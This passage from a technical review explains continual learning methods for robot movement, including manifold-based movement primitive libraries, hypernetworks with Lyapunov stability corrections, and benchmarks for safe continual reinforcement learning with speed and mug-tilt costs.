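Mitchell and colleagues found little work that combines continual learning with outputs on a manifold, and they call one method "pioneering". Daab and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology posted that method in December 2023 and published it in 2024. It learns hand movements from demonstrations that arrive one at a time, and it stores each movement, such as approaching an object or lifting it, as a separate entry in a library. It uses no neural network, and each entry has its own weights, which are updated with simple formulas.

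Daab and colleagues let memory grow with the number of movements in the library but not with the number of demonstrations. This limit rules out replaying stored demonstrations. It also rules out the decoder that Duan and colleagues used on the polishing robot, because that decoder needs every training output. Several earlier systems for learning movements one by one also break the limit, because they keep every demonstration or a model of each.

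### A path plus a correction

A movement primitive is a compact description of one movement that a robot can speed up, slow down or redirect. Daab and colleagues build on the via-point movement primitive, which comes from *Learning Via-Point Movement Primitives with Inter- and Extrapolation Capabilities* (2019). It describes a movement as a direct path from start to goal plus a correction that gives the movement its shape, such as the arc of a hand that reaches over a cup. For positions in flat space,

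$$y(\varphi) = h(\varphi) + f(\varphi), \qquad h(\varphi) = h_0 + \varphi\,(h_1 - h_0), \qquad f(\varphi) = \Psi(\varphi)\,w$$

The phase $\varphi$ runs from 0 at the start $h_0$ to 1 at the goal $h_1$. $\Psi(\varphi)$ contains the values of fixed bump-shaped functions, each peaking at a different phase, and the weights $w$ set how much each bump contributes. A via-point is a pose that the hand must pass through on the way. To add one, the system bends the direct path so that the path plus the correction equals the pose at the via-point's phase.

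A full pose consists of a position and an orientation, and the orientation is a unit quaternion, so adding a correction to it would change its length. The 2019 version learned three of the correction's four components and computed the fourth from the unit-length condition. Daab and colleagues instead use a geodesic as the direct path and make the correction a tangent vector:

$$h(\varphi) = \mathrm{Exp}_{h_0}\big(\varphi\, \mathrm{Log}_{h_0}(h_1)\big), \qquad y(\varphi) = \mathrm{Exp}_{h(\varphi)}\big(f_{h(\varphi)}(\varphi)\big)$$

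For example, suppose a path on the ordinary unit sphere runs from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), and the correction at its halfway point, (0.707, 0.707, 0), is 0.2 towards the north pole. Adding the correction to the halfway point gives (0.707, 0.707, 0.2), which has length 1.02. The exponential map instead gives (0.693, 0.693, 0.199), which has length one. Its output has length one for a correction of any size, so the constraint always holds.

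Daab and colleagues' warning against normalisation rests partly on a robot experiment in Rozo and Dave's *Orientation Probabilistic Movement Primitives on Riemannian Manifolds* (2021). A person guided a robot arm four times through lifting an object, turning it and putting it back. Rozo and Dave then trained a manifold model, a model that approximates the unit-length condition, and a model that represents orientation with three angles. All three reproduced the movement about equally well. But when the arm had to pass through a new pose 8.5 seconds into the movement, the manifold model adapted smoothly, while the other two produced jerky and less accurate paths.

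### Carrying vectors across the sphere

The exponential map returns a valid point only if the correction is tangent to the sphere at the point where the system applies it. But the weights belong to the tangent space at the start of the path. At (1, 0, 0), the vector (0, 0.2, 0) is tangent and points along the path to (0, 1, 0). At (0, 1, 0), the same vector points straight out of the sphere, and the exponential map formula gives (0, 1.179, 0).

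Parallel transport solves this by carrying a tangent vector along a path while keeping it tangent to the surface. The vector becomes (−0.2, 0, 0) at (0, 1, 0), where it still points forward along the path. As Rozo and Dave explain, parallel transport preserves the inner product of any two vectors, and therefore their lengths and the angle between them. A correction that pushes the hand to the left of its path at the start therefore pushes it to the left by the same amount at the end.

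Learning from several demonstrations needs a second transport. Each demonstration starts from a different orientation, so its weights lie in a different tangent space, and averaging them number by number would mix unrelated directions. Daab and colleagues carry all the corrections to the tangent space at one fixed reference point $o$. Two identical movements from different parts of the sphere can still have different corrections there, because transport turns each correction by an amount that depends on where the movement started. A rotation $R$ removes this difference by lining up each demonstration's start-to-goal direction with one default direction, so that "left of the path" means the same thing for all of them. The method omits the rotation when a movement ends where it began, because that movement has no start-to-goal direction.

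*Unraveling the Single Tangent Space Fallacy* (Jaquier, Rozo and Asfour, 2023) criticises encoding all the data in the tangent space at one point, which distorts distances, especially for data far from that point. When Jaquier and colleagues fitted a model this way to C-shaped data on a sphere, it predicted data in the empty space inside the C. Daab and colleagues also learn in one tangent space, but they carry only the corrections to it, and transport preserves the corrections' lengths. Distortion in their method should therefore depend on how far a demonstration strays from its direct path, not on how far it is from $o$.

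### Adding, improving, removing and merging

For the shape of each movement, the library stores three things: the number of demonstrations $n$, the mean $\mu$ of their weight vectors, and the second moment $S$, which is the average of $x x^\top$ over the weight vectors $x$. From these it can recover the covariance, which describes how much the demonstrations vary:

$$\Sigma = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(S - \mu\mu^\top\right)$$

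To add a movement, the system fits weights $x$ to its first demonstration and sets $n = 1$, $\mu = x$ and $S = xx^\top$. To improve the movement with a further demonstration, it computes

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{n\mu + x}{n+1}, \qquad S_{\text{new}} = \frac{nS + xx^\top}{n+1}$$

Suppose there is only one weight, and three demonstrations give it the values 2, 4 and 9. The mean goes from 2 to 3 to 5, and the second moment from 4 to 10 to 33.67. The variance is then 1.5 × (33.67 − 25) = 13, the same as when calculated directly from the three values.

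Removing a movement just deletes its entry. Merging combines two entries $A$ and $B$ that describe the same kind of movement into one entry $C$:

$$n_C = n_A + n_B, \qquad \mu_C = \frac{n_A\mu_A + n_B\mu_B}{n_C}, \qquad S_C = \frac{n_A S_A + n_B S_B}{n_C}$$

Batch estimation, which uses all the demonstrations at once, would give exactly the same results, because $n\mu$ and $nS$ are sums and the order of addition does not matter. Rudi and colleagues' regression can discard its data for the same reason. Both methods need fixed features, which here are the bump functions. A pose has seven numbers, so with 20 bump functions for each, a movement has 140 weights. Storing its count, mean and second moment takes 19,741 numbers, regardless of how many demonstrations there are.

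The library also avoids catastrophic forgetting between movements, since learning to pour doesn't change the entry for lifting. Within an entry, the oldest demonstration counts as much as the newest. But every movement needs its own entry, and practice at one does not help with another.

### Splitting

Sometimes one entry covers two ways of moving and needs to be split. This is harder, because the library does not store which demonstration belonged to which way of moving. Suppose four demonstrations gave a weight the values 2, 2, 2 and 6, so the entry holds $n = 4$, $\mu = 3$ and $S = 12$. A fifth demonstration gives 6, and the operator decides to split the entry into $A$ and $B$.

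Daab and colleagues assume that the new demonstration is typical of $A$ and that half of the earlier ones belonged to each group. The merging formula, run backwards, then gives

$$\mu_A = x, \qquad \mu_B = 2\mu_C - x$$

In the example, $A$ correctly gets 6, but $B$ gets 0 instead of 2. If the four earlier values had been 2, 2, 6 and 6, the stored mean would have been 4 and $B$ would have been 2.

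The second moments can cause a more serious problem. Setting $S_A = xx^\top$ and again computing $S_B$ from the merging formula gives $S_B = 2 \times 12 - 36 = -12$ in the example, so $B$ has a negative variance, which is impossible. With many weights, the equivalent failure is a covariance matrix that no probability distribution can have. Daab and colleagues avoid this by giving both groups the covariance $\sigma^2 I$, where $\sigma$ is one third of the distance between the two means. This covariance is valid whenever the means differ, but it discards the entry's record of how the demonstrations vary.

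The method also halves each group's count, so that new demonstrations correct the guess faster. In the example, $B$ starts with a count of 1 instead of 2, and one more demonstration at 2 moves its mean from 0 to 1 instead of 0.67. Daab and colleagues want the operations to make mistakes reversible, but a split does not in general restore two movements that an operator merged in error. A bad split makes the movement less accurate, but the orientations remain valid because $\mu_B$ is a combination of tangent vectors at $o$ and so is also tangent there.

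### Averaging orientations

To carry out a movement, the robot also needs a start pose, a goal pose, any via-points and a duration. The library averages these over the demonstrations too. For orientations, it replaces the ordinary average with the Fréchet mean, the point on the manifold whose average squared geodesic distance to the data is smallest. Finding that point usually requires all the data, so Daab and colleagues use an incremental version:

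$$\hat q_{n+1} = \mathrm{Exp}_{\hat q_n}\left(\frac{1}{n+1}\, \mathrm{Log}_{\hat q_n}(x_{n+1})\right)$$

The estimate moves $1/(n+1)$ of the way along the geodesic towards the new orientation $x_{n+1}$. For three points on the unit circle at 0°, 90° and 90°, the estimate starts at 0°, moves half of the 90° to 45°, and then moves a third of the remaining 45° to 60°. It stays on the circle throughout. The ordinary average of the three points is (0.333, 0.667), which has length 0.745 and so is not on the circle. Normalising it gives a point at 63.4°, which is valid but is not the Fréchet mean.

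On this circle, the incremental estimate equals the batch one, but in curved spaces in general it depends on the order of the data, as *Robust Estimation in metric spaces* (2025) points out. For the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the Fréchet mean is (0.577, 0.577, 0.577), but the incremental estimate, taking the points in that order, is (0.612, 0.612, 0.5), about 5.3° away. *Statistics on the (compact) Stiefel manifold* (2017) proves that, for rotations, an estimator of this kind converges to the true mean as independent samples accumulate. Daab and colleagues consider convergence sufficient for their purpose. A robot that has seen only three or four demonstrations is far from that limit, but the incremental and batch estimates should be close if the demonstrations have similar orientations.

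The Fréchet mean may not be unique if the data are too spread out. According to a theorem that *SphereVAD* (2026) uses, it exists and is unique if all the data points lie less than 90° from the same point on the sphere. Repeated starts of one hand movement should easily meet this condition if the recorded quaternions have consistent signs.

*Computing Fréchet Means on Unknown Submanifolds of Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) shows that the incremental update is a form of stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train neural networks. Each step in the library follows the manifold instead of the flat space of a network's weights, so the stored orientation remains valid after every update.

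### Tests on recorded movements

Daab and colleagues tested the library on recordings of people's hands during household tasks. They compared the weights learned one demonstration at a time with weights learned from all the demonstrations at once, and expressed the differences as distances and angles.

| Operation | Difference in position | Difference in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Add and improve | 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ mm | below detection limit |
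| Merge | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ mm | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ degrees |
| Split, two groups | 22.5 and 39.0 mm | 3.2 and 6.7 degrees |
| Same data without a split | 34.1 and 68.2 mm | 4.9 and 9.9 degrees |

The first row comes from movements towards an object before sweeping. The merge combined six demonstrations of lifting before cutting with three of lifting before peeling. In both cases the differences are rounding error, as the formulas predict.

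The system split the entry for the hand's retreat after transferring something. The entry fitted its first four demonstrations poorly, and the fifth triggered the split. The two resulting groups had three and two demonstrations, so the assumption of equal shares was wrong. The system then assigned each of four more demonstrations to the more probable group, which brought the totals to six and three.

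Without the split, the single mean is twice as far from the smaller group as from the larger one, as expected when one group has three demonstrations and the other has six. The two groups are therefore about 102 mm apart. Splitting reduced the position error by 34% for the larger group and 43% for the smaller one, but the smaller group's estimate was still off by more than a third of the distance between the groups. Splitting is clearly better than leaving the entry alone, but it is a poor substitute for keeping the nine demonstrations.

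Another test examined via-points in nine demonstrations of pouring. If the system does not identify a via-point, it treats the detour as part of the movement's general shape, which distorts the weights. With no via-points, the average mismatch between demonstration and reconstruction was 53.8 on a scale that combines position and orientation. One via-point reduced it to between 20.5 and 22.6, depending on how the system chose the phase, and allowing up to three reduced it to about 10. Trying every phase took 82 seconds and fit no better than placing the via-point where the mismatch was largest, which took a third of a second.

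On a manifold, there is no formula for the bend in the path that makes the movement pass through a via-point, so the system searches for it by gradient descent. As with Duan and colleagues' search, stopping early affects the movement's accuracy but not its validity.

### What the library leaves to people

Every update preserves the unit-length constraint on the quaternion, which guarantees only that the output is a valid orientation. The hand could still hold a cup upside down. Positions are ordinary coordinates in three-dimensional space, so the library does nothing to keep a hand away from an obstacle. If an arm's tip must stay on a sphere, an engineer could use the same formulas with that sphere in place of flat space, but would have to specify the sphere in advance.

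Other quantities in the library have bounds that the method does not enforce. The phase of a via-point must lie between 0 and 1, and a duration must be positive, yet the library fits both with Gaussians, which extend beyond any bound. Daab and colleagues accept this because they expect the values to vary little. Averaging is harmless here, since an average of positive durations is positive, but splitting can break the bounds. If the values 2, 2, 2 and 6 in the earlier example were durations in seconds and the fifth demonstration took 7 seconds, the splitting formula would give the second group a duration of −1 second.

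People also make most of the decisions. In the tests, Daab and colleagues specified which operation to apply and when, and they assumed someone had already cut the recordings perfectly into separate movements. They plan to automate the choice of operation by checking how probable a new demonstration is under the existing entries and how similar the entries are to one another. They define two operations in time, one that joins movements that always occur together and one that cuts a long movement into parts, but they leave the formulas for these to future work.

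The group has since turned to sharing one library among different robots. Daab, Rietsch and Asfour (2025), in *Cross-Embodiment Movement Primitive Library*, outline a project that would use reinforcement learning to translate stored movements into joint movements for each robot. The translation would have to keep each robot within its physical limits and prevent its parts from colliding, neither of which the exponential map guarantees.

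## Nine household motions in one network: validity and stability built in

Storing all the movements in one neural network, rather than in separate entries as in Daab and colleagues' library, brings back the risk of forgetting. Auddy, Hollenstein and colleagues at the University of Innsbruck built such a system in *Continual Learning from Demonstration of Robotics Skills* (2022). It learned 26 drawn shapes one after another without keeping old demonstrations. In November 2023 the group posted a successor that learns position and orientation together and is designed to make every motion end at its goal. They tested it on nine household tasks, including opening a box, shelving a bottle and pouring, which people had taught a robot arm by guiding it.

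In both versions, the network that carries out a motion takes the current pose $x$ of the hand and outputs a velocity $f_\theta(x)$. A solver follows these velocities in small steps to trace the path. This kind of model is called a neural ordinary differential equation. Training reduces the squared distance between the traced path and the demonstrated one. The network also receives time as an input, because a path that crosses itself needs two different velocities at the same point.

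### A network that outputs weights

A hypernetwork is a network whose outputs are the weights of another network. The Innsbruck hypernetwork $H$ has weights $h$ of its own. For task $m$ it takes a short list of numbers $e_m$, the task embedding, and outputs the weights $\theta_m = H(e_m, h)$ of the network that performs the task. Training adjusts $h$ and $e_m$ together, and then freezes $e_m$. With tasks numbered from 1, the loss for task $m$ is

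$$L_{\text{total}} = L_m\big(H(e_m, h)\big) + \frac{\beta}{m-1} \sum_{l=1}^{m-1} \big\lVert H(e_l, h^{\text{old}}) - H(e_l, h) \big\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error on the new motion. The second, scaled by $\beta$, penalizes changes in the weights that the hypernetwork outputs for each old task, measured from before the new training began. This penalty needs the old embeddings but no old demonstrations. An embedding for a robot task has 256 numbers, whereas nine demonstrations of 1,000 poses each, at seven numbers per pose, take 63,000.

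EWC trains a single set of weights to suit every task. Auddy and colleagues point out that a hypernetwork can output weights for a new task that are far from those for the old one. In the two-weight example above, it could output (1, 0) for the old task and (0, 1) for the new one, instead of an invalid point in between for both. But the old weights can still drift despite the penalty, so any property that must hold exactly has to be built into the design of the network that $H$ generates.

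For a robot task, that network has about two million weights. A hypernetwork with 300 units in its last hidden layer would need about 600 million weights to output them all at once. The group's chunked hypernetwork outputs them in pieces of 8,192, using the same final layer each time and an extra input that identifies the piece. The ordinary hypernetwork in their experiments generates a much smaller network.

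The sum in the penalty grows with every task. Over $N$ tasks, each training step involves 0, then 1, then 2 comparisons, and so on, which adds up to $N(N-1)/2$. For 26 tasks that is 325. The 2023 version picks one old task at random in each step and compares only that one:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_m\big(H(e_m, h)\big) + \beta\, \big\lVert H(e_k, h^{\text{old}}) - H(e_k, h) \big\rVert^2, \qquad k \text{ drawn at random from } 1, \dots, m-1$$

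The total falls from 325 to 25, and training computation grows linearly with the number of tasks instead of quadratically. On the nine robot tasks, the shortcut performed as well as the full sum. The group recommends it for about ten tasks with at most ten dimensions, because each old task comes up less often as the number of tasks grows. Each of the eight old robot tasks came up about 5,000 times during the last one's 40,000 training steps, while each old drawn shape came up only about 600 times during the 15,000 steps for the last of the 26 shapes.

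### Orientations as rotation vectors

To keep orientations valid, the system learns them in the tangent space at the goal orientation $q_{\text{goal}}$. It converts each recorded quaternion $q_t$ into a rotation vector of three numbers,

$$r_t = \mathrm{Log}(\bar q_t * q_{\text{goal}})$$

where $*$ is quaternion multiplication and $\bar q_t$ is the reverse of the rotation $q_t$. The direction of $r_t$ is the axis about which the hand must turn to reach the goal, and its length is half the remaining angle. Three position coordinates and three rotation coordinates make up the six numbers that the network learns. The group multiplies the rotation vectors by five for training, which gives errors in orientation more influence on the loss.

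After training, the exponential map turns each predicted vector back into a quaternion, which is valid whatever the weights are.

Both versions of the work give the return step as $q_{\text{goal}} * \mathrm{Exp}(r_t)$, but undoing the formula above requires $q_{\text{goal}} * \mathrm{Exp}(-r_t)$. Suppose the hand starts at 0° and must turn 40° about a vertical axis. The rotation vector then has a length of 20°, and the printed formula returns 80° instead of the original 0°. The robot performed its tasks, so the error is probably only in the printed formula. A check on the quaternion's length would not catch the mistake, because 80° is still a valid orientation.

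### Correcting the velocity

The hand can have a valid orientation at every step and still not reach the goal. The 2023 version therefore adds a second generated network, which computes a Lyapunov function $V$. This function is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a bowl. If it keeps falling fast enough along a motion, the motion must approach the goal.

The method comes from Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*. They require $V$ to fall at a rate of at least $\alpha V$, and they correct any predicted velocity $\hat f(x)$ that does not achieve this:

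$$f(x) = \hat f(x) - \nabla V(x)\, \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\nabla V(x) \cdot \hat f(x) + \alpha V(x)\big)}{\lVert \nabla V(x) \rVert^2}$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ points in the direction in which $V$ rises fastest. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

Take a motion along a line with its goal at 0, $V = x^2/2$ and $\alpha = 1$. At $x = 1$, the gradient is 1 and $V$ is 0.5. If the network predicts a velocity of +1, away from the goal, $V$ would rise at a rate of 1 when it must fall at a rate of at least 0.5. The excess is 1.5, and subtracting it gives a corrected velocity of −0.5. If the network predicts −1 instead, $V$ already falls fast enough, and the velocity stays at −1. In more dimensions, the correction changes only the part of the velocity that points up or down the slope of $V$, so the hand can still move sideways and follow a curve.

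One printed version of the Innsbruck formula differs by putting $\alpha V$ outside the ReLU. It gives the same answer, −0.5, for the prediction of +1, but it gives −1.5 for −1 because it subtracts $\alpha V$ even when nothing needs correcting. Motions would still converge, but the formula would alter velocities that the network had learned correctly, so Manek and Kolter's formula is the one to use.

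Their proof also depends on $V$ having no second low point where a motion could get stuck. They compute $V$ with a network that is convex in its input and add a small multiple of $\lVert x \rVert^2$. Convexity requires some weights to be positive, so in their tests they pass those weights through a function whose output is always positive. A convex $V$ can be too strict for some motions, so they offer an optional invertible distortion of the input that loosens this restriction.

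Manek and Kolter prove convergence for any bounded weights in the two networks, trained or not, so in continual learning no later update can remove the guarantee, even if it badly damages the old motion. The Innsbruck group illustrated this with an untrained chunked hypernetwork, whose motions all ended at the goal from 50 random starting positions. Without the Lyapunov function, an untrained hypernetwork produced random paths.

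The robot must be given each task's goal along with the task's embedding, because the weights do not store the goal. The proof places the goal at zero, and the return step for orientations uses $q_{\text{goal}}$ directly.

### A gap at the goal

In *Stable Robot Motions on Manifolds*, Boetius, Abdelnaby and colleagues (2025) report a flaw in this guarantee that they found when their own training runs failed. At the goal, $\nabla V$ is zero, so the correction has no direction to act in and the predicted velocity may not be zero. The goal may therefore not be a resting point. The researchers list the Innsbruck system among those affected.

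Suppose the network predicts +1 everywhere on the line above. To the right of the goal, the corrected velocity is $-x/2$, which brings the hand back. At the goal itself, the velocity is still +1, so a solver with a time step of 0.01 moves a hand resting at 0 to 0.01, and the hand then drifts back slowly. The error is tiny in this example, but Boetius and colleagues report that the jump in velocity caused some of their training runs to abort, while in others the goal seemed to shift. A learned velocity close to zero at the goal can mask the problem, but later training could change that velocity.

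The repair is simple. Subtracting the network's output at the goal from its output everywhere makes the predicted velocity zero there for any weights.

Manek and Kolter prove their stability theorem for velocities that depend only on the current state, but the Innsbruck networks also depend on time. The Innsbruck group argues that this doesn't affect stability, and its tests of end points support that in practice.

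### Tests on drawn shapes and robot tasks

The 26 drawn shapes come from LASA, a common dataset of two-dimensional trajectories, with seven demonstrations of each shape. The group also joined shapes to make three harder sequences of ten tasks each, in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. On every dataset they compared hypernetworks with a separate network for each task, plain sequential training, and replay of all old data. On the 26 shapes they added synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses, which penalise changes to important weights much as EWC does. They ran each method five times with the Lyapunov function and five times without.

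The group measured position errors with dynamic time warping, which aligns two paths in time before adding up the distances between them. A robot motion counted as accurate if this total was below 3,000 for a path of 1,000 points. The limit for orientation error was 0.08 radians, or about 4.6°. After each task, they tested the new motion and all the earlier ones. The table gives the median percentage of accurate results over the five runs on the nine robot tasks.

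| Method | Position, without $V$ | Position, with $V$ | Orientation, without $V$ | Orientation, with $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network per task | 87 | 88 | 90 | 96 |
| Replay of all data | 60 | 80 | 74 | 92 |
| Hypernetwork | 76 | 85 | 78 | 92 |
| Chunked hypernetwork | 53 | 73 | 69 | 86 |
| Plain sequential training | 16 | 17 | 17 | 20 |

Nine tasks give 45 such tests, and nine of these are on the task just learned. A robot that performs only its latest task therefore scores 20%, and plain sequential training does no better. The hypernetworks retain most of the motions, and the ordinary hypernetwork with $V$ comes within a few percentage points of separate networks.

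The methods that penalize changes to important weights failed on the 26 shapes. With the Lyapunov function, synaptic intelligence was 2% accurate and memory aware synapses 8%, compared with 88% for the hypernetwork and 70% for its chunked form. All of these methods received an input that identified the task, so the penalty methods did not fail because they confused one shape with another.

The group also averages accuracy with five other measures: how well a method remembers, how much its model grows, how much old data it stores, how much its training slows down, and how large the final model is. The chunked hypernetwork with $V$ has the highest average on the robot tasks, at 0.90 for position and 0.92 for orientation. This average is a poor measure of whether old skills survive. Separate networks forget nothing but score 0.70 for position because they take up so much space, barely above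 the 0.68 for plain sequential training, which forgets nearly everything.

### Does stability reduce forgetting?

$V$ clearly helps the chunked hypernetwork on the 26 shapes. Without $V$, the network's errors begin to rise after about six tasks, and its overall accuracy is 39%. With $V$, it retains all 26 shapes and reaches 70%. The group's measure of remembering, which is 1 when accuracy on old tasks does not fall, improves from 0.72 to 0.90.

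On the robot tasks, there was less forgetting to prevent. For position, remembering rises from 0.95 to 0.97 while accuracy rises from 53% to 73%, so most of the accuracy gain must come from learning each new motion better. For orientation, remembering improves more, from 0.90 to 0.98.

Separate networks gain little or no position accuracy from the Lyapunov function, so it seems to help mainly when tasks compete for the same weights. The group suggests that the constraint forces a small model to use its weights more efficiently. A simpler possible explanation is that small errors in predicted velocity add up along a path, and the correction limits the resulting drift by continually drawing the hand towards the goal. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

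To test convergence, the group started the trained robot from positions that no one had demonstrated. For each of the 26 shapes, they drew 100 random starting points from a box 50 cm wide around the original start and measured how far from the goal each motion ended. The chunked hypernetwork converged with $V$ but was prone to diverge without it. They also let motions run 100 or 200 steps past the 1,000-step demonstrations. The hand stayed near the goal when the network included $V$, but without $V$ it drifted away in many of the tasks.

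### Converging along the wrong path

A motion can converge to its goal without following the path it was trained on. Under plain sequential training with $V$, the correction still brings every old motion to its goal, but nearly all of the old paths are lost, and accuracy is 17%. A robot that has to pour or open a box needs the path as well as the end point.

A wrong path can also be dangerous. Suppose a hand must travel from (1, 0) to (0, 0), in metres, and a demonstration leads it around a vase at (0.5, 0). Later training makes the network forget the detour, so it now predicts a velocity straight towards the goal. The function $V = \lVert x \rVert^2/2$ decreases all the way along this straight line, so the correction does not activate and the hand hits the vase.

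Orientation has the same weakness. An arm that tilts a cup of coffee on the way across the kitchen but sets it down upright satisfies both built-in constraints.

Keeping out of forbidden regions therefore needs its own constraint. In *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, Binny, Anand and colleagues (2026) treat safety and stability as two requirements and learn motions that meet both, even when some of the demonstrations are unsafe. They tested the method on LASA shapes and recordings from a real arm.

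### Orientations far from the goal

The Innsbruck system represents all orientations as rotation vectors in the tangent space at the goal, which distorts the differences between orientations far from the goal. If two orientations are each rotated 20° from the goal about perpendicular axes, they are 28.2° apart, and the distance between their rotation vectors is 28.3°. If each is rotated 120°, the true difference is 151° and the distance between the vectors is 170°. At 180°, the figures are 180° and 255°.

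The distortion can make the loss exaggerate an error early in a motion, when the hand is still turned far from its final orientation. It does not affect validity or convergence.

Boetius and colleagues define the motion on the manifold itself. Their network predicts a velocity in the tangent space at the current orientation $x$:

$$g(x) = P_x\big(u(x) - u(x_{\text{goal}})\big)$$

Here $u$ is an ordinary network and $P_x$ removes the part of its output that points off the manifold. The subtraction repairs the gap at the goal. They then apply a version of the Lyapunov correction that takes the gradient along the manifold and uses geodesic distance inside $V$. One of their solvers traces the motion by repeatedly taking a short step with the exponential map at the current orientation, so each step stays close to its base point. On the set of unit quaternions, a motion field like this cannot bring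 every starting point to a single goal, so their guarantee leaves out a finite number of points.

They also found that an existing version of LASA for curved sets was too easy. Its motions stay close to the goal, where the manifold is nearly flat, so it favours methods that use a single tangent space. They made a version with motions twenty times as fast, which cover much more of the manifold.

Even on five difficult quaternion shapes, using a single tangent space worked surprisingly well. Solving the motion in the tangent space at the goal gave an average error of 0.184, compared with 0.166 for the step-by-step solver and 0.182 for a third solver, numerically the most accurate of the three. According to Boetius and colleagues, the networks learn to compensate for the solver's inaccuracy. These errors were measured on the training demonstrations, so they do not show how well the compensation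 works beyond those demonstrations.

The result is only indirect evidence about the Innsbruck system, which learns its velocities in the flat space from the start and so has no approximate solver to compensate for. If a robot learns tasks in sequence and the compensation is in the weights, later training can also erase it, like anything else the network has learned.

Boetius and colleagues also use the nine Innsbruck robot tasks, but they train on them together, as a joint motion of up to nine arms. This tests how well the method works in many dimensions but does not test forgetting. A hypernetwork could in principle generate the weights of their networks. The guarantee would still hold, because it comes from the design of the velocity field and not from how the weights were obtained. The paths would still depend on how well the hypernetwork retains earlier tasks.

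## Damaged robots and a coffee mug: is safety remembered?

The exponential map and the Lyapunov correction work because an engineer can write the constraint as a formula for the model's output. A rule against knocking over a mug has no such simple formula, because whether the mug tips depends on where it stands, how the arm moves and what the gripper touches. Robots therefore often learn such rules from experience, and they can forget them.

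In April 2026, Coursey and colleagues tested how well this kind of safety lasts over a sequence of tasks. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) had run a smaller pilot on two of the three benchmarks in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*.

### What the learner should achieve

Write $J_j(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ on task $j$, $C_j(\pi)$ for its expected total cost there, and $d_j$ for the limit on that cost. When the robot reaches task $k$, safe continual reinforcement learning means solving

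$$\max_\pi\ J_k(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_j(\pi) \ge J_j^{\text{best}} - \varepsilon \ \text{ for } j < k, \qquad C_j(\pi) \le d_j \ \text{ for } j \le k$$

Here $J_j^{\text{best}}$ is the best expected reward the robot reached on old task $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is the small loss the definition allows. The pilot used a looser definition, in which all tasks shared one fixed set of limits and remembering was desirable but not required.

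A robot training on task $k$ usually cannot rerun the old tasks, so it cannot check whether it still meets their conditions. None of the methods in the study solves the problem directly. They optimise reward on the current task, sometimes with a cost limit, and some add a weight penalty or stored data to protect the old tasks.

### Three benchmarks

The first robot, HalfCheetah, is a simulated runner with a front leg, a back leg and six motors. Every million training steps, it loses one of its legs or gets it back. The second robot, Ant, has four legs. It starts intact, loses both back legs, recovers them, loses both front legs, and so on through eight stages, ending intact. The damage is drastic because a single policy in the pilot could handle milder changes, such as a different mass or friction, without continual learning.

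Both robots earn reward for running forwards and have a speed limit. Each step above the limit has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. The benchmarks build on Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* tasks, which set the limit at half the top speed of a robot trained without one. For Ant, the limit is about 2.62 metres per second.

Reward and safety therefore conflict, but a robot that has forgotten how to run obeys the speed limit perfectly.

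The third benchmark, Safe Continual World, uses a robot arm from *Meta-World* (2019), a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. The arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence once. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, in a random position that the robot observes. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lies flat. Each episode runs for 500 steps even if the mug falls over, so a mug that falls at the start can add about 45,000 to the episode's total cost.

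Coursey and colleagues first tried a harder sequence of ten tasks. Most were too difficult for their training methods in the time allowed, even without the mug, so they chose three similar tasks in which the arm reaches forward and pushes something.

### Training with and without a cost limit

The plain baseline is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, but limits how much the policy can gain from changing in one update. It maximises

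$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\right]$$

where $A_t$, the advantage, estimates how much better the action was than the policy's average. The ratio $\rho_t$ divides the action's new probability by its old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good action brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%. PPO ignores cost altogether.

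Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) does take cost into account. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, designed it for constrained Markov decision processes. Each update from policy $\pi_k$ solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[A(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[A_C(s,a)] \le d, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

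$J_C$ is the expected discounted cost, $d$ is its limit, and $A_C$ is the advantage computed from cost instead of reward. The first condition keeps the new policy's predicted cost within the limit. The second keeps the new policy close to the old one, where the prediction is reliable.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost after such an update is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

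where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage, in size, of the new policy's actions in any state. The bound can be very loose. Take $\delta = 0.01$ and $d = 25$, as in the study, with a discount factor of 0.99 and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$. The bound is then about 165, although the discounted cost of speeding at every step is only 100.

CPO also has no memory of earlier tasks. Its predictions use data from the current environment, and its theory assumes that training starts from a policy that already meets the limit. After a leg breaks off or the goal changes, the old policy may not meet that limit.

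### Two ways to add safety to EWC

The study adds the EWC penalty to PPO's loss and estimates each parameter's importance from the policy's behaviour at the end of each task. Plain PPO with EWC protects whatever behaviour earned reward, whether or not it was safe.

Safe EWC changes the reward to

$$r_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - 5\,c(s,a)$$

The robot then learns to avoid penalties, and EWC is meant to preserve the resulting behaviour. For Ant, running at twice the speed limit instead of at the limit would earn about 2.6 more points per step for speed but lose 5 for the violation, so speeding like this no longer increases its total reward.

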